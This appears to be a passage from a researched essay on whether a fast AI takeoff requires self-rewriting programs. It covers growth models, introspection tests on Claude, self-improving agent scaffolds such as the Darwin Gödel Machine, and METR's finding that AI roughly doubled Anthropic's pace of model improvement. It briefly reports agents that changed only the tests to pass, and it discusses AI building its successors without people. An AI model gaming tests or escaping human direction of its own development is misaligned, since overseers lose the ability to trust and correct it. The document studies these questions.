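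The commenter uses the example to argue against Byrnes. Programs took many years to get through the human range at Go, even though that version of AlphaGo Zero did so in about a day. The final version used a bigger network and apparently needed more computing power to reach the same levels. Comparing two moments in one training run can also make progress look faster than it was. The commenter estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computing power, provided that researchers adapted the program properly to each amount.

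The commenter's broader objection is that weak versions of a new algorithm usually come first. Researchers would run an inefficient version on a huge cluster well before anyone could run an efficient one on a gaming card, and they could combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. On this view, AI would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. The commenter also doubts that a simple core implies quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still needed many years to develop one.

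Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff requires some ingredient that is slow to improve. It must let an AI look impressive but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. The commenter proposes efficiency, since the first versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and reducing that requirement could take a while. That seems plausible. Byrnes describes a coherent way to get a hard takeoff without a seed AI, but its likelihood depends on an algorithm that nobody has seen.

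### Researchers that build their successors

Most recent work on fast takeoff starts from AI systems that replace human AI researchers. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI could run the whole cycle of research, from choosing questions and designing experiments to testing new systems. They focus on software, which includes network designs, training methods, data and scaffolds, because better software can run on existing chips. They conclude that the first AI able to do all this could create dramatically more advanced AI "within months", even if computing power stayed fixed.

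The automated researchers in this scenario improve AI mainly by designing and training new networks. They might also edit the scaffolds they work in, which would be a limited kind of self-rewriting, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

The growth model behind such estimates comes from the economics of ideas. In a version by the economist Charles Jones, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out, technology *A* improves at the rate

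d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. *β*, which is positive, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research, and *C* is the computing power available for it, the amount of research labour is

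*L* = *C* · *A*

because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting this for *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Higher efficiency now makes further ideas harder to find, but it also increases the number of researchers looking for them. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the exponent of *A* is above 1, so growth is faster than exponential and in the equation *A* becomes infinite in a finite time.

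Eth and Davidson tried to find out which effect is stronger by comparing two historical rates. When efficiency grows by a steady percentage each year, the model implies that

growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *L* = *λ*/*β*

For example, if the number of researchers grows by 20 percent a year and efficiency by 30 percent, *λ* is 1.5 times *β*. They found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which points to an exponent above 1.

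The finding is useful but uncertain. Those human researchers also had more computing power every year, and some of the progress attributed to them may have depended on it. An intelligence explosion would also be very far from steady growth, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves measuring the return to research outside steady growth to future work.

### An exponent of 1.2

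Suppose that *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, so that the exponent is 1.2, and that computing power stays constant. The fixed quantities *δ* and *C*^*λ* then combine into a single number *k*:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*^1.2

If *A* starts at 1, *k* is also its first rate of growth. When *k* is 1 a year, *A* would double in the first year if it didn't accelerate. The solution is

*A* = 1 / (1 − 0.2*kt*)⁵

This becomes infinite when 0.2*kt* reaches 1, after 5/*k* years. The table gives the time to reach three points on the curve. The middle one, a factor of 1,024, equals the ten doublings in the earlier example.

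| First rate of growth | *A* doubles | *A* reaches 1,024 | *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 7.8 months | 3 years 9 months | 5 years |
| 10 a year | 24 days | 4½ months | 6 months |
| 130 a year | 44 hours | 10½ days | 2 weeks |

All three curves have the same shape and grow faster than exponentially, but the first takes years and only the last is a hard takeoff. The exponent determines whether growth accelerates. The duration also depends on *k*, which a debate about the exponent does not settle.

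A hard takeoff doesn't need an exponent above 1 either. With an exponent of exactly 1 and *k* at 130 a year, ten doublings take less than three weeks.

More computing power could increase *k*. With *λ* at 0.6, raising *k* from 1 a year to 10 would take about 46 times as much computing power, and raising it to 130 would take more than 3,000 times as much. If researchers duplicated none of one another's work, *λ* would be 1, and the same increases would take 10 and 130 times as much.

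Two weaknesses affect the model's durations. Like Yudkowsky's equations, it omits the generation time on which Ord's theorem depends. It also uses *A* to measure efficiency rather than intelligence, so a thousandfold rise could mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability, which is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he warns that an AI with unlimited efficiency might still be poor at tasks where no simple procedure can rate the answers.

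### Several years of progress in one

In the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that such an explosion has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from both more computing power and better software.

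These changes would be drastic but much slower than the old hard takeoff. If AI would take ten years to get from human level to far beyond it at the recent pace, fitting those years into one would give a one-year takeoff. Fitting them into three weeks would require progress about 170 times as fast as now. A figure of "more than ten years" doesn't rule this out, but it gives little reason to expect it.

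Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if it never accelerated further. Society would face a decade of progress every year, with little time to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems. The transition therefore might not be manageable even if takeoff takes longer than hours.

### The case for a dependence

One argument that a hard takeoff does need self-rewriting is that most of these routes include a slow step. If a takeoff takes three weeks and ten passes, each pass has about two days. New chips take years, and a training run for one of the largest networks can take longer than the entire takeoff. Copying an AI is quick but can't be repeated indefinitely on the same chips. A program that edits its own code needs neither new chips nor a new training run. It could make a change, test it and start using it within an hour, so it may be the only kind of AI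 that could fit enough improvements into a few weeks.

This is a good argument if the takeoff requires many passes. It doesn't apply to Byrnes's scenario, in which a single training run completes the takeoff. It also doesn't apply if the algorithms are so productive that a second run of a week or two is enough to complete it.

Training runs might also become much shorter. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training each generation could take months, and that fixed computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run at once. But they note that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so automated researchers might keep shortening them. Suppose training a successor takes 60 days at first and each generation halves the time. After five generations, or about 116 days, a run would take less than two days. If the AI is still near human level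 at that point, a hard takeoff could follow without a program that rewrites itself. However, the researchers would have used the efficiency gains from those four months mainly to shorten training, and they couldn't also use those same gains to train a more capable network.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), that developers can improve AI capabilities significantly without expensive retraining. Ord's list of possible feedback loops includes an AI that finds ways to fine-tune its own weights, or train them a little further. The AI would be improving itself directly, but it could do so without changing its source code. This might take hours or days, although nobody has shown that such gains could continue until the AI reached superintelligence.

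A program that rewrites itself may not be able to improve in short cycles for long. If the gains from quick edits soon run out, as Ord expects for scaffolds, the program would have to make deeper changes. It might then have to wait for the same kinds of tests and training runs as an automated researcher building a successor.

A hard takeoff would therefore need self-rewriting only if no single step could cover most of the distance, and if training and fine-tuning could not produce large gains in a few days but code edits could. All three could be true, so evidence that AI can't usefully rewrite itself should make a hard takeoff seem less likely, because it removes one of the few routes with short passes. It should matter much less to someone who expects an algorithm like Byrnes's, since that takeoff could be over before the AI changed any of its own code.

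## Why trained neural networks do not match the seed AI design

An AI system such as ChatGPT has three layers that someone could try to rewrite. The weights contain the network's abilities, the training code and data produced those weights, and the scaffold gives the network its tools, memory and instructions. To improve itself through any layer, the system would have to read that layer, change it and test whether the change helped. So far it can do all three fairly quickly only with its scaffold, which contains very little of its ability.

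Trained networks also start differently from a seed AI. Yudkowsky's "imbecilic mind" would help to build itself from an early stage. By the time a trained network can contribute to AI research, it has already done most of its learning, and it did not direct that learning. No leading system began with little ability and reached its current level by improving itself.

### Reading the weights

A computer can load a trillion weights in minutes, but working out what each one does is harder. Most weights in a neural network seem to serve many purposes at once, whereas the number 18 in the thermostat's source code serves one.

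Researchers commonly suppose that a network represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many units, and that it fits in more concepts than it has units by letting the patterns overlap. Two units, for example, can represent three concepts:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The numbers in each pair are the outputs of the first and second unit. Someone who wants to weaken concept A might halve the weights that drive the first unit, but this also distorts B and C, which use the same unit. A large network has thousands of units in each layer and no list of the concepts they represent. Programmers name the parts of a program and give them separate functions so that other people can follow it, whereas training adjusts weights only to reduce error.

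A network might still know something about itself through introspection, as people know what they are thinking about without examining their neurons. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, by planting concepts in its activations. Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's units while it runs, whereas the weights stay fixed.

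Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording Claude's activations just before it answered a request to talk about dust, then subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations while it replied, and asked whether it had noticed anything. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before it used the word, or it could have inferred the answer from its own output.

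Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so it was not just becoming more agreeable. The model usually detected nothing when an injection was too weak, and often rambled about the concept or produced nonsense when it was too strong. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

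These results are impressive, but they depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 replies out of 50 suggested awareness of the concept. He tested models from 2025 and earlier, and later ones may do better. But even perfect performance would show only that a network could identify what it was thinking about. A seed AI would have to know how its thinking works and which part to alter. Lindsey notes that language models can misdescribe the methods they use to do calculations, and knowledge of those methods is much closer to what a seed AI needs.

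*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, estimates how much of a network's activity the network can report. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers averaged over a thousand texts to find the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They treated combinations of a few such patterns as reportable. Across the full patterns for many concepts, the reportable part typically made up only 6 to 7 percent of each pattern, measured by variance.

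The researchers then asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, they replaced the concept it had chosen with another, for example soccer with rugby. The substitute was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they changed only the reportable part of the pattern, and in 5 percent when they made an equally large change to the rest.

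Much of what a network does well seems to happen outside the reportable part. Claude continued a story set in the past in the right tense, although the concept "past" did not appear in the reportable part. The concept appeared there when researchers asked directly when the events took place. Anthropic also reports that with the reportable part blocked, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning.

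The exact percentages depend on the method, which covers only concepts that match single items in the model's vocabulary and so probably misses some. But a network that can't report most of its routine processing would have difficulty redesigning it by introspection.

A trained network such as Claude could try to study itself from the outside. The mathematical tools that researchers use on Claude would also work if Claude ran them on a copy of its own weights, much as a neurologist could study a scan of her own brain. Current tools can detect that a network is representing the concept of rugby, but they can't identify which weights to change to make it better at mathematics. Better tools might eventually make weights readable enough for deliberate redesign.

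### Changing the weights

A network can change its weights without understanding them, because a training program makes the changes. In SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2025, a language model reads a passage and writes notes on some of its implications. An ordinary training program fine-tunes the model on these notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. A second, slower loop uses trial and error to reinforce the kinds of notes that led to good answers.

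After fine-tuning on the passages alone, the model answered 33.5 percent of the questions correctly. After it had practiced writing notes, fine-tuning with its own notes raised this to 47 percent. Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, which is fast enough for a hard takeoff if such gains could continue. But the model was fairly small, the lessons were short, and it tended to forget earlier passages as it studied new ones.

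SEAL edits itself only in a loose sense, because the model writes the notes it trains on but the training algorithm determines which weights change. A student who picks a textbook also changes her own brain without knowing which connections will strengthen. The notes mostly add content, in Hanson's sense. The slower loop does make the model better at learning from what it reads, but neither loop changes the training algorithm.

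### Training code as a possible seed

Training code is ordinary source code, so a language model can read and edit it, and models have already made useful changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the best. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 percent. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of that size. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 percent of Google's computing power.

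Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small language model. Their best results rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Claude could train its successor 52 times as fast, because the test code leaves plenty of room for improvement, whereas engineers at AI companies have already spent years removing waste from the code they use. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent improvement is probably a better guide to how much more speed was possible in 2025, though newer models might find more.

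Changes that make code faster are also easier to test than changes that make a network learn better. A program can test a speed-up by running the old and new versions briefly, confirming that they produce nearly the same numbers and comparing the times. Someone has to train a network with a new learning method to find out whether it produces a more capable network. Speeding up code is close to the first of Yudkowsky's four stages, in which an AI improves code without changing its method.

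The training data is harder to work with. Anyone can read a page of it, but the data for a leading model can run to trillions of words, and it is difficult to predict what the network will learn from any one page.

**The objection that the seed is still there**

A defender of the seed AI idea could say that the seed is the training program rather than the weights. The core of that program may be short enough for one programmer to understand, and all of the network's abilities grow from it. Once a network can improve the program, the improved program can produce a better network, which can improve the program again. On this view, the weights need not be readable, because this process never has to edit them directly.

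The objection is right that the training code is a small, readable program at the start of a recursive process. But the code specifies how a network will learn, and very little about what the network will be able to do afterwards. It is like a genome, and the trained network is like an adult. A geneticist who could edit human DNA perfectly would still have to wait for a child to grow up to learn whether a change had made it more intelligent, and the geneticist would be no more intelligent than before. Similarly, a network that edits its training code doesn't change itself. The benefit goes to the next network trained with that code, so this is successor-building.

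Testing every idea in a full training run would be extremely slow, but researchers can try most ideas on small networks. If a small test takes an hour and a full run takes 60 days, an AI could perform 1,440 small tests, one after another, during a single full run. It could then combine the best hundred changes in the next large network, though some changes that help a small network may do nothing for a large one or make it worse. Small tests reduce the number of full runs needed, but the AI doing the research gets no more capable until a large enough run produces its replacement.

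### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Self-rewriting already works at the scaffold layer. An early example was STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023. They began with a short program, called a "seed improver", that prompted a language model for several improved versions of any program it received and returned the highest-scoring one. Then they gave the seed improver its own code to improve.

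When STOP used GPT-4 as its language model, later versions of its improver did better on average. Some used well-known search methods, such as keeping a population of candidate programs and combining the best. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse as it rewrote itself. STOP never changed the language model's weights, and Zelikman and colleagues did not consider it full recursive self-improvement.

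Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the idea further with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. Theirs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their main experiment and began with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each round then worked as follows:

1. The system selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
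2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, studies a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to its code.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own scaffold, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it works, even if it scores worse than its parent.

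The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few working descendants. For an agent that solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + *n*) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5)))

If neither agent has children, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be selected as a parent as one that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine children and the other still has none, their chances are almost equal. This makes the system more likely to return to mediocre agents, some of which contain ideas that become useful later.

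**What the machine gained**

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate experiment, the share solved on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the leading open-source agent built by people, which solved 51 percent of the same problems.

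The improvements were sensible and ordinary. One let the agent view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file. Another made it try again if it produced no solution or changed only the tests. Later versions generated several solutions and used a language model to choose the best.

To measure how much self-improvement mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every new agent. It reached 39 percent on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 percentage points came without any improvement in the agent writing the new ones. Self-improvement added the other 11, a useful gain, though they report repeated runs of the full system only for Polyglot, where the results were stable. A version that kept only the latest working agent, with no archive, reached 23 percent.

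The benefits transferred unevenly to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the best SWE-bench scaffold, it solved 59.5 percent of the problems, compared with 19 percent with the original scaffold. But the best Polyglot scaffold, developed with a different language model, raised its score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Some of the improvements probably corrected weaknesses that other models didn't have.

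A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The system produced its 80 agents two at a time, so each pair took roughly eight hours on average. Editing a scaffold may take only minutes, but the agent then has to attempt dozens of programming problems before anyone knows whether the edit helped. Testing one agent on 60 problems cost about $350.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clear advance on EURISKO, whose edits to its own control loop always caused bugs. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could still edit code. But it could not change the archive, the selection rule, the tests or the language model that supplied nearly all of its intelligence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its training script and update the model, but they did not attempt this because training is expensive.

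### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine also decides what to improve using a fixed procedure that its designers wrote for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program that includes both the code that performs a task and the code that proposes changes, so it can rewrite how it looks for improvements.

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one. It also learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, reaching 71 percent accuracy, against 63 percent for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent scored zero, mainly because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. On a third task, designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people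 had customised for paper review and robotics scored slightly lower, but the differences were not statistically significant.

More importantly, the hyperagents' skill at making improvements transferred to a new kind of task. The researchers took hyperagents developed on tasks involving papers and robots, froze the code that made the improvements, and used them to build graders for mathematical proofs. These hyperagents made substantial progress where the original one typically made none. Among other things, they had learned to keep a memory of past attempts and to track performance. This is an example of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, in which the gains improve the process that produces them.

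It is still a limited example because the language model's weights and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for selecting parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several other projects that have tried different forms of the same idea. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its program while it is running. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its scaffold, especially its tools, in the middle of a software task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is likely to be, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Gödel Agent and Live-SWE-Agent are closer to the original picture of a running program that edits itself, but they edit only the scaffold.

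| | Weights | Training code and data | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | No, the network becomes useful only after extensive training | The core code can be short, but has no abilities of its own | Often short, but useless without a capable network |
| **Readable** | Barely, even with special tools | The code is, but the data is vast | Yes |
| **Self-understanding** | Unreliable reports on a small part of the network's activity | Good for speeding up code, poor for predicting what a network will learn | Good enough to suggest useful changes, which still need testing |
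| **Self-editing** | Indirectly, by choosing what to train on | An AI can edit it, but the result is a new network | Yes, apart from what the designers fix |
| **Time to test a change** | Under a minute in SEAL, longer for broad abilities | Short for small networks, weeks or months for the largest | Hours in the Darwin Gödel Machine |

No column matches the seed AI design. A system that could edit all three layers would come closer, since it could improve its scaffold in hours while a new network was being trained. But its largest gains would probably still have to come from training.

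### What remains of the old idea

Yudkowsky no longer describes advanced AI as something that programmers build piece by piece. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares say that modern AIs are grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the training process but not the enormous collection of numbers it produces, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider a cause for concern.

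In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger had earlier answered critics who wondered why Yudkowsky had spent so much time on the subject. They still believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rapidly improve far beyond people, and said that this, rather than the prediction of a seed AI, had always been the important conclusion. They acknowledged one large change over the previous decade, which was that people might fumble their way to extremely powerful AI before it had done much to improve itself.

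Paul Christiano replied with what he called the "boring picture". Improving AI is one of many jobs, so he expected AI to become good at it at roughly the same time as at other difficult jobs. AI would take over some parts of research while people still contributed to others, and progress would speed up over years. He expected the improvements to come from familiar sources such as larger networks, better data and better training methods. He saw no reason to expect a sharp threshold at which an AI becomes able to improve itself.

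Christiano also thought that events were evidence against Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic" sense, a special faculty for perceiving code. Language models learned to program without needing one, in much the same style as people and with similar tools. The systems in this section fit his description well. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits files, reads error logs and runs tests, as a human programmer would. This supports Christiano's account of how AI improves AI, though it doesn't show how fast the process will become.

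Soares conceded that self-improvement is easier to start in "a clean mind than in a huge opaque model", and that it might not matter until the most dangerous period was over. But he still expected sudden jumps. He thought humans had crossed some threshold that chimpanzees had not, without rewriting their brains, and that AI could cross a similar one. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused such thresholds with the point at which self-improvement takes off. So at least one prominent believer in a fast takeoff has given up much of the seed AI design and does not rely on it.

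Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps make better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion would require a technology that could plan and carry out the development of its successor without people. In late 2026, Ball saw abundant evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion.

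Ball's distinction helps with questions about human control but does not cover architecture. A network with fixed weights could run an entire laboratory that builds its successor, which would be strong recursion without self-rewriting. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself, yet people chose its language model, its goal and its tests. Ball also acknowledges that weak recursion need not be slow.

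In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio asks a more basic question about what "self" means in "recursive self-improvement". If it means the scaffold, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself. If it means the scaffold and the network together, the machine changed a small part of itself and left most of its abilities unchanged. If it means a whole AI company, including its engineers and data centres, the company has been using its products to improve itself for some time. A claim that AI is "improving itself" is therefore hard to assess until someone specifies which parts are changing.

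Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would keep improving, because copies of one network have the same training and may converge on the same ideas. The experiments partly support him, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress without its archive of varied agents. But they also suggest that fairly simple software can preserve enough variety for a loop to continue for a while.

His argument about judgement is stronger. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers assessed the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. This suggests a weakness that the coding systems could largely avoid, because people had already chosen a goal for them and written tests to measure which agents were better.

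## How fast AI improves AI when gains pass through training runs

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, though people still direct most of the work and the largest gains still come from training new networks. The best evidence on the speed of this process comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

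### The loop in order

One pass round the loop has six steps, although a company runs many passes at once and the steps overlap.

1. **Idea.** A researcher thinks of a change that might make the next model better, such as a new training method. AI can suggest ideas, but people still choose most of the directions.
2. **Code.** Someone writes the program that tests the idea. AI has shortened this step the most. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports.
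3. **Small experiments.** Researchers try the change on small networks. AI can set up more of these tests and run them side by side, but each one occupies chips until it finishes.
4. **Training run.** The most promising changes go into a large new network. This step still waits on computing power and data.
5. **Evaluation.** Staff test what the new network can do and whether it is safe to use. Programs can mark tasks with clear answers quickly, but someone has to judge open-ended work.
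6. **Internal use.** Employees receive the new model and use it on the next round of ideas and code.

Anthropic has published one measure of the second step. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code per day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Engineers now mostly direct and review the code.

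A large saving on one step may shorten the whole loop only slightly. For example, a pass through the loop might take 26 weeks: two for ideas, six for code, six for small experiments, ten for training, one for evaluation and one for distributing the new model to staff. If AI made the coding ten times as fast, the pass would still take 20.6 weeks. If ideas, code, evaluation and distribution took no time, it would take 16 weeks, which is only about 1.6 times as fast.

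But AI can also increase the gain from each pass. If researchers can test ten ideas in the time they used to spend on one, they may have more good changes to put into the next training run. The company's models would then improve faster even if no training run finished sooner. A rising benchmark score could reflect either larger gains or shorter passes. The difference matters for a hard takeoff because larger gains from a two-month training run still take two months to arrive.

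### Anthropic at twice its old pace

METR's staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staffing figures and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the analysis.

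Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff also said that a clear acceleration would have been surprising beforehand, since research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

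Press accounts give different ranges for the true rate because METR published several. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it could be between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Infobae's range is closer to METR's statement that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR based that judgement on all the evidence and attached no probability to it.

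| What the figure describes | Speed compared with the old rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI trend in the main analysis | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI trend under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Trend with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |

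The confidence interval in the second row understates the uncertainty about the true rate. It covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One such assumption is how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, changing this assumption produces the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

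The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Scores for Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely adapted to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the wider comparison would understate its progress. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later acceleration.

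A single unusually good model can also look like a faster trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The scores of newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. They are also why METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published.

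Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can mark, so progress on them may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 test of AI agents' solutions to real software problems. The people who maintained the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks. But METR also found signs that AECI had sometimes understated growth in the models' effects on real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models' abilities at AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that measurement is becoming harder in general.

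### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, the simplest reading is that Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 without AI's help.

The 80 percent figure is a subjective estimate. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed to the speed-up. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

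Employees told METR that AI was still speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". The measured speed-up therefore comes from people and AI working together, and it doesn't show how fast the loop would run without the people.

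**What Anthropic removed**

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that these details could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

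McCandlish accepted that the removals make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods, but it does less to explain why outsiders should trust the 80 percent estimate when they cannot see the reasons for it.

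thezvi suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be true, because METR called it the most informative. But METR also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't safely assume that the missing pages would raise the estimate.

### Three models between July and October

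Anthropic had trained several models that it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames and dates of three:

- Model 2 finished training in July 2026.
- Model 3 finished in August or September.
- Model 4 finished in September or October.

These dates are only a month or two apart, but a generation may take longer than that because training runs can overlap. Suppose each run lasts four months and a new one starts every month. One model will finish each month, but the model that finishes in August could not have helped design the one that finishes in September, because the September model's run began in May.

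Calculating a generation time, the time one full pass takes, requires knowing when each training run began, whether the models were separate designs, and how much each model helped to build the next. The day most employees can use a model is a better starting point than the end of training, because the model can then begin to affect other people's research. METR used this date to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

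The dates alone also don't support a hard takeoff, because ten full passes would take ten months even if each took only a month.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

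The polls are weak evidence. Staff answered them with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR gave the results little weight. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Even so, a large gain for each researcher could be consistent with a much smaller gain for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large the individual gain would have to be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She starts from the fact that a model's ability depends on both software and the computing power used to train it:

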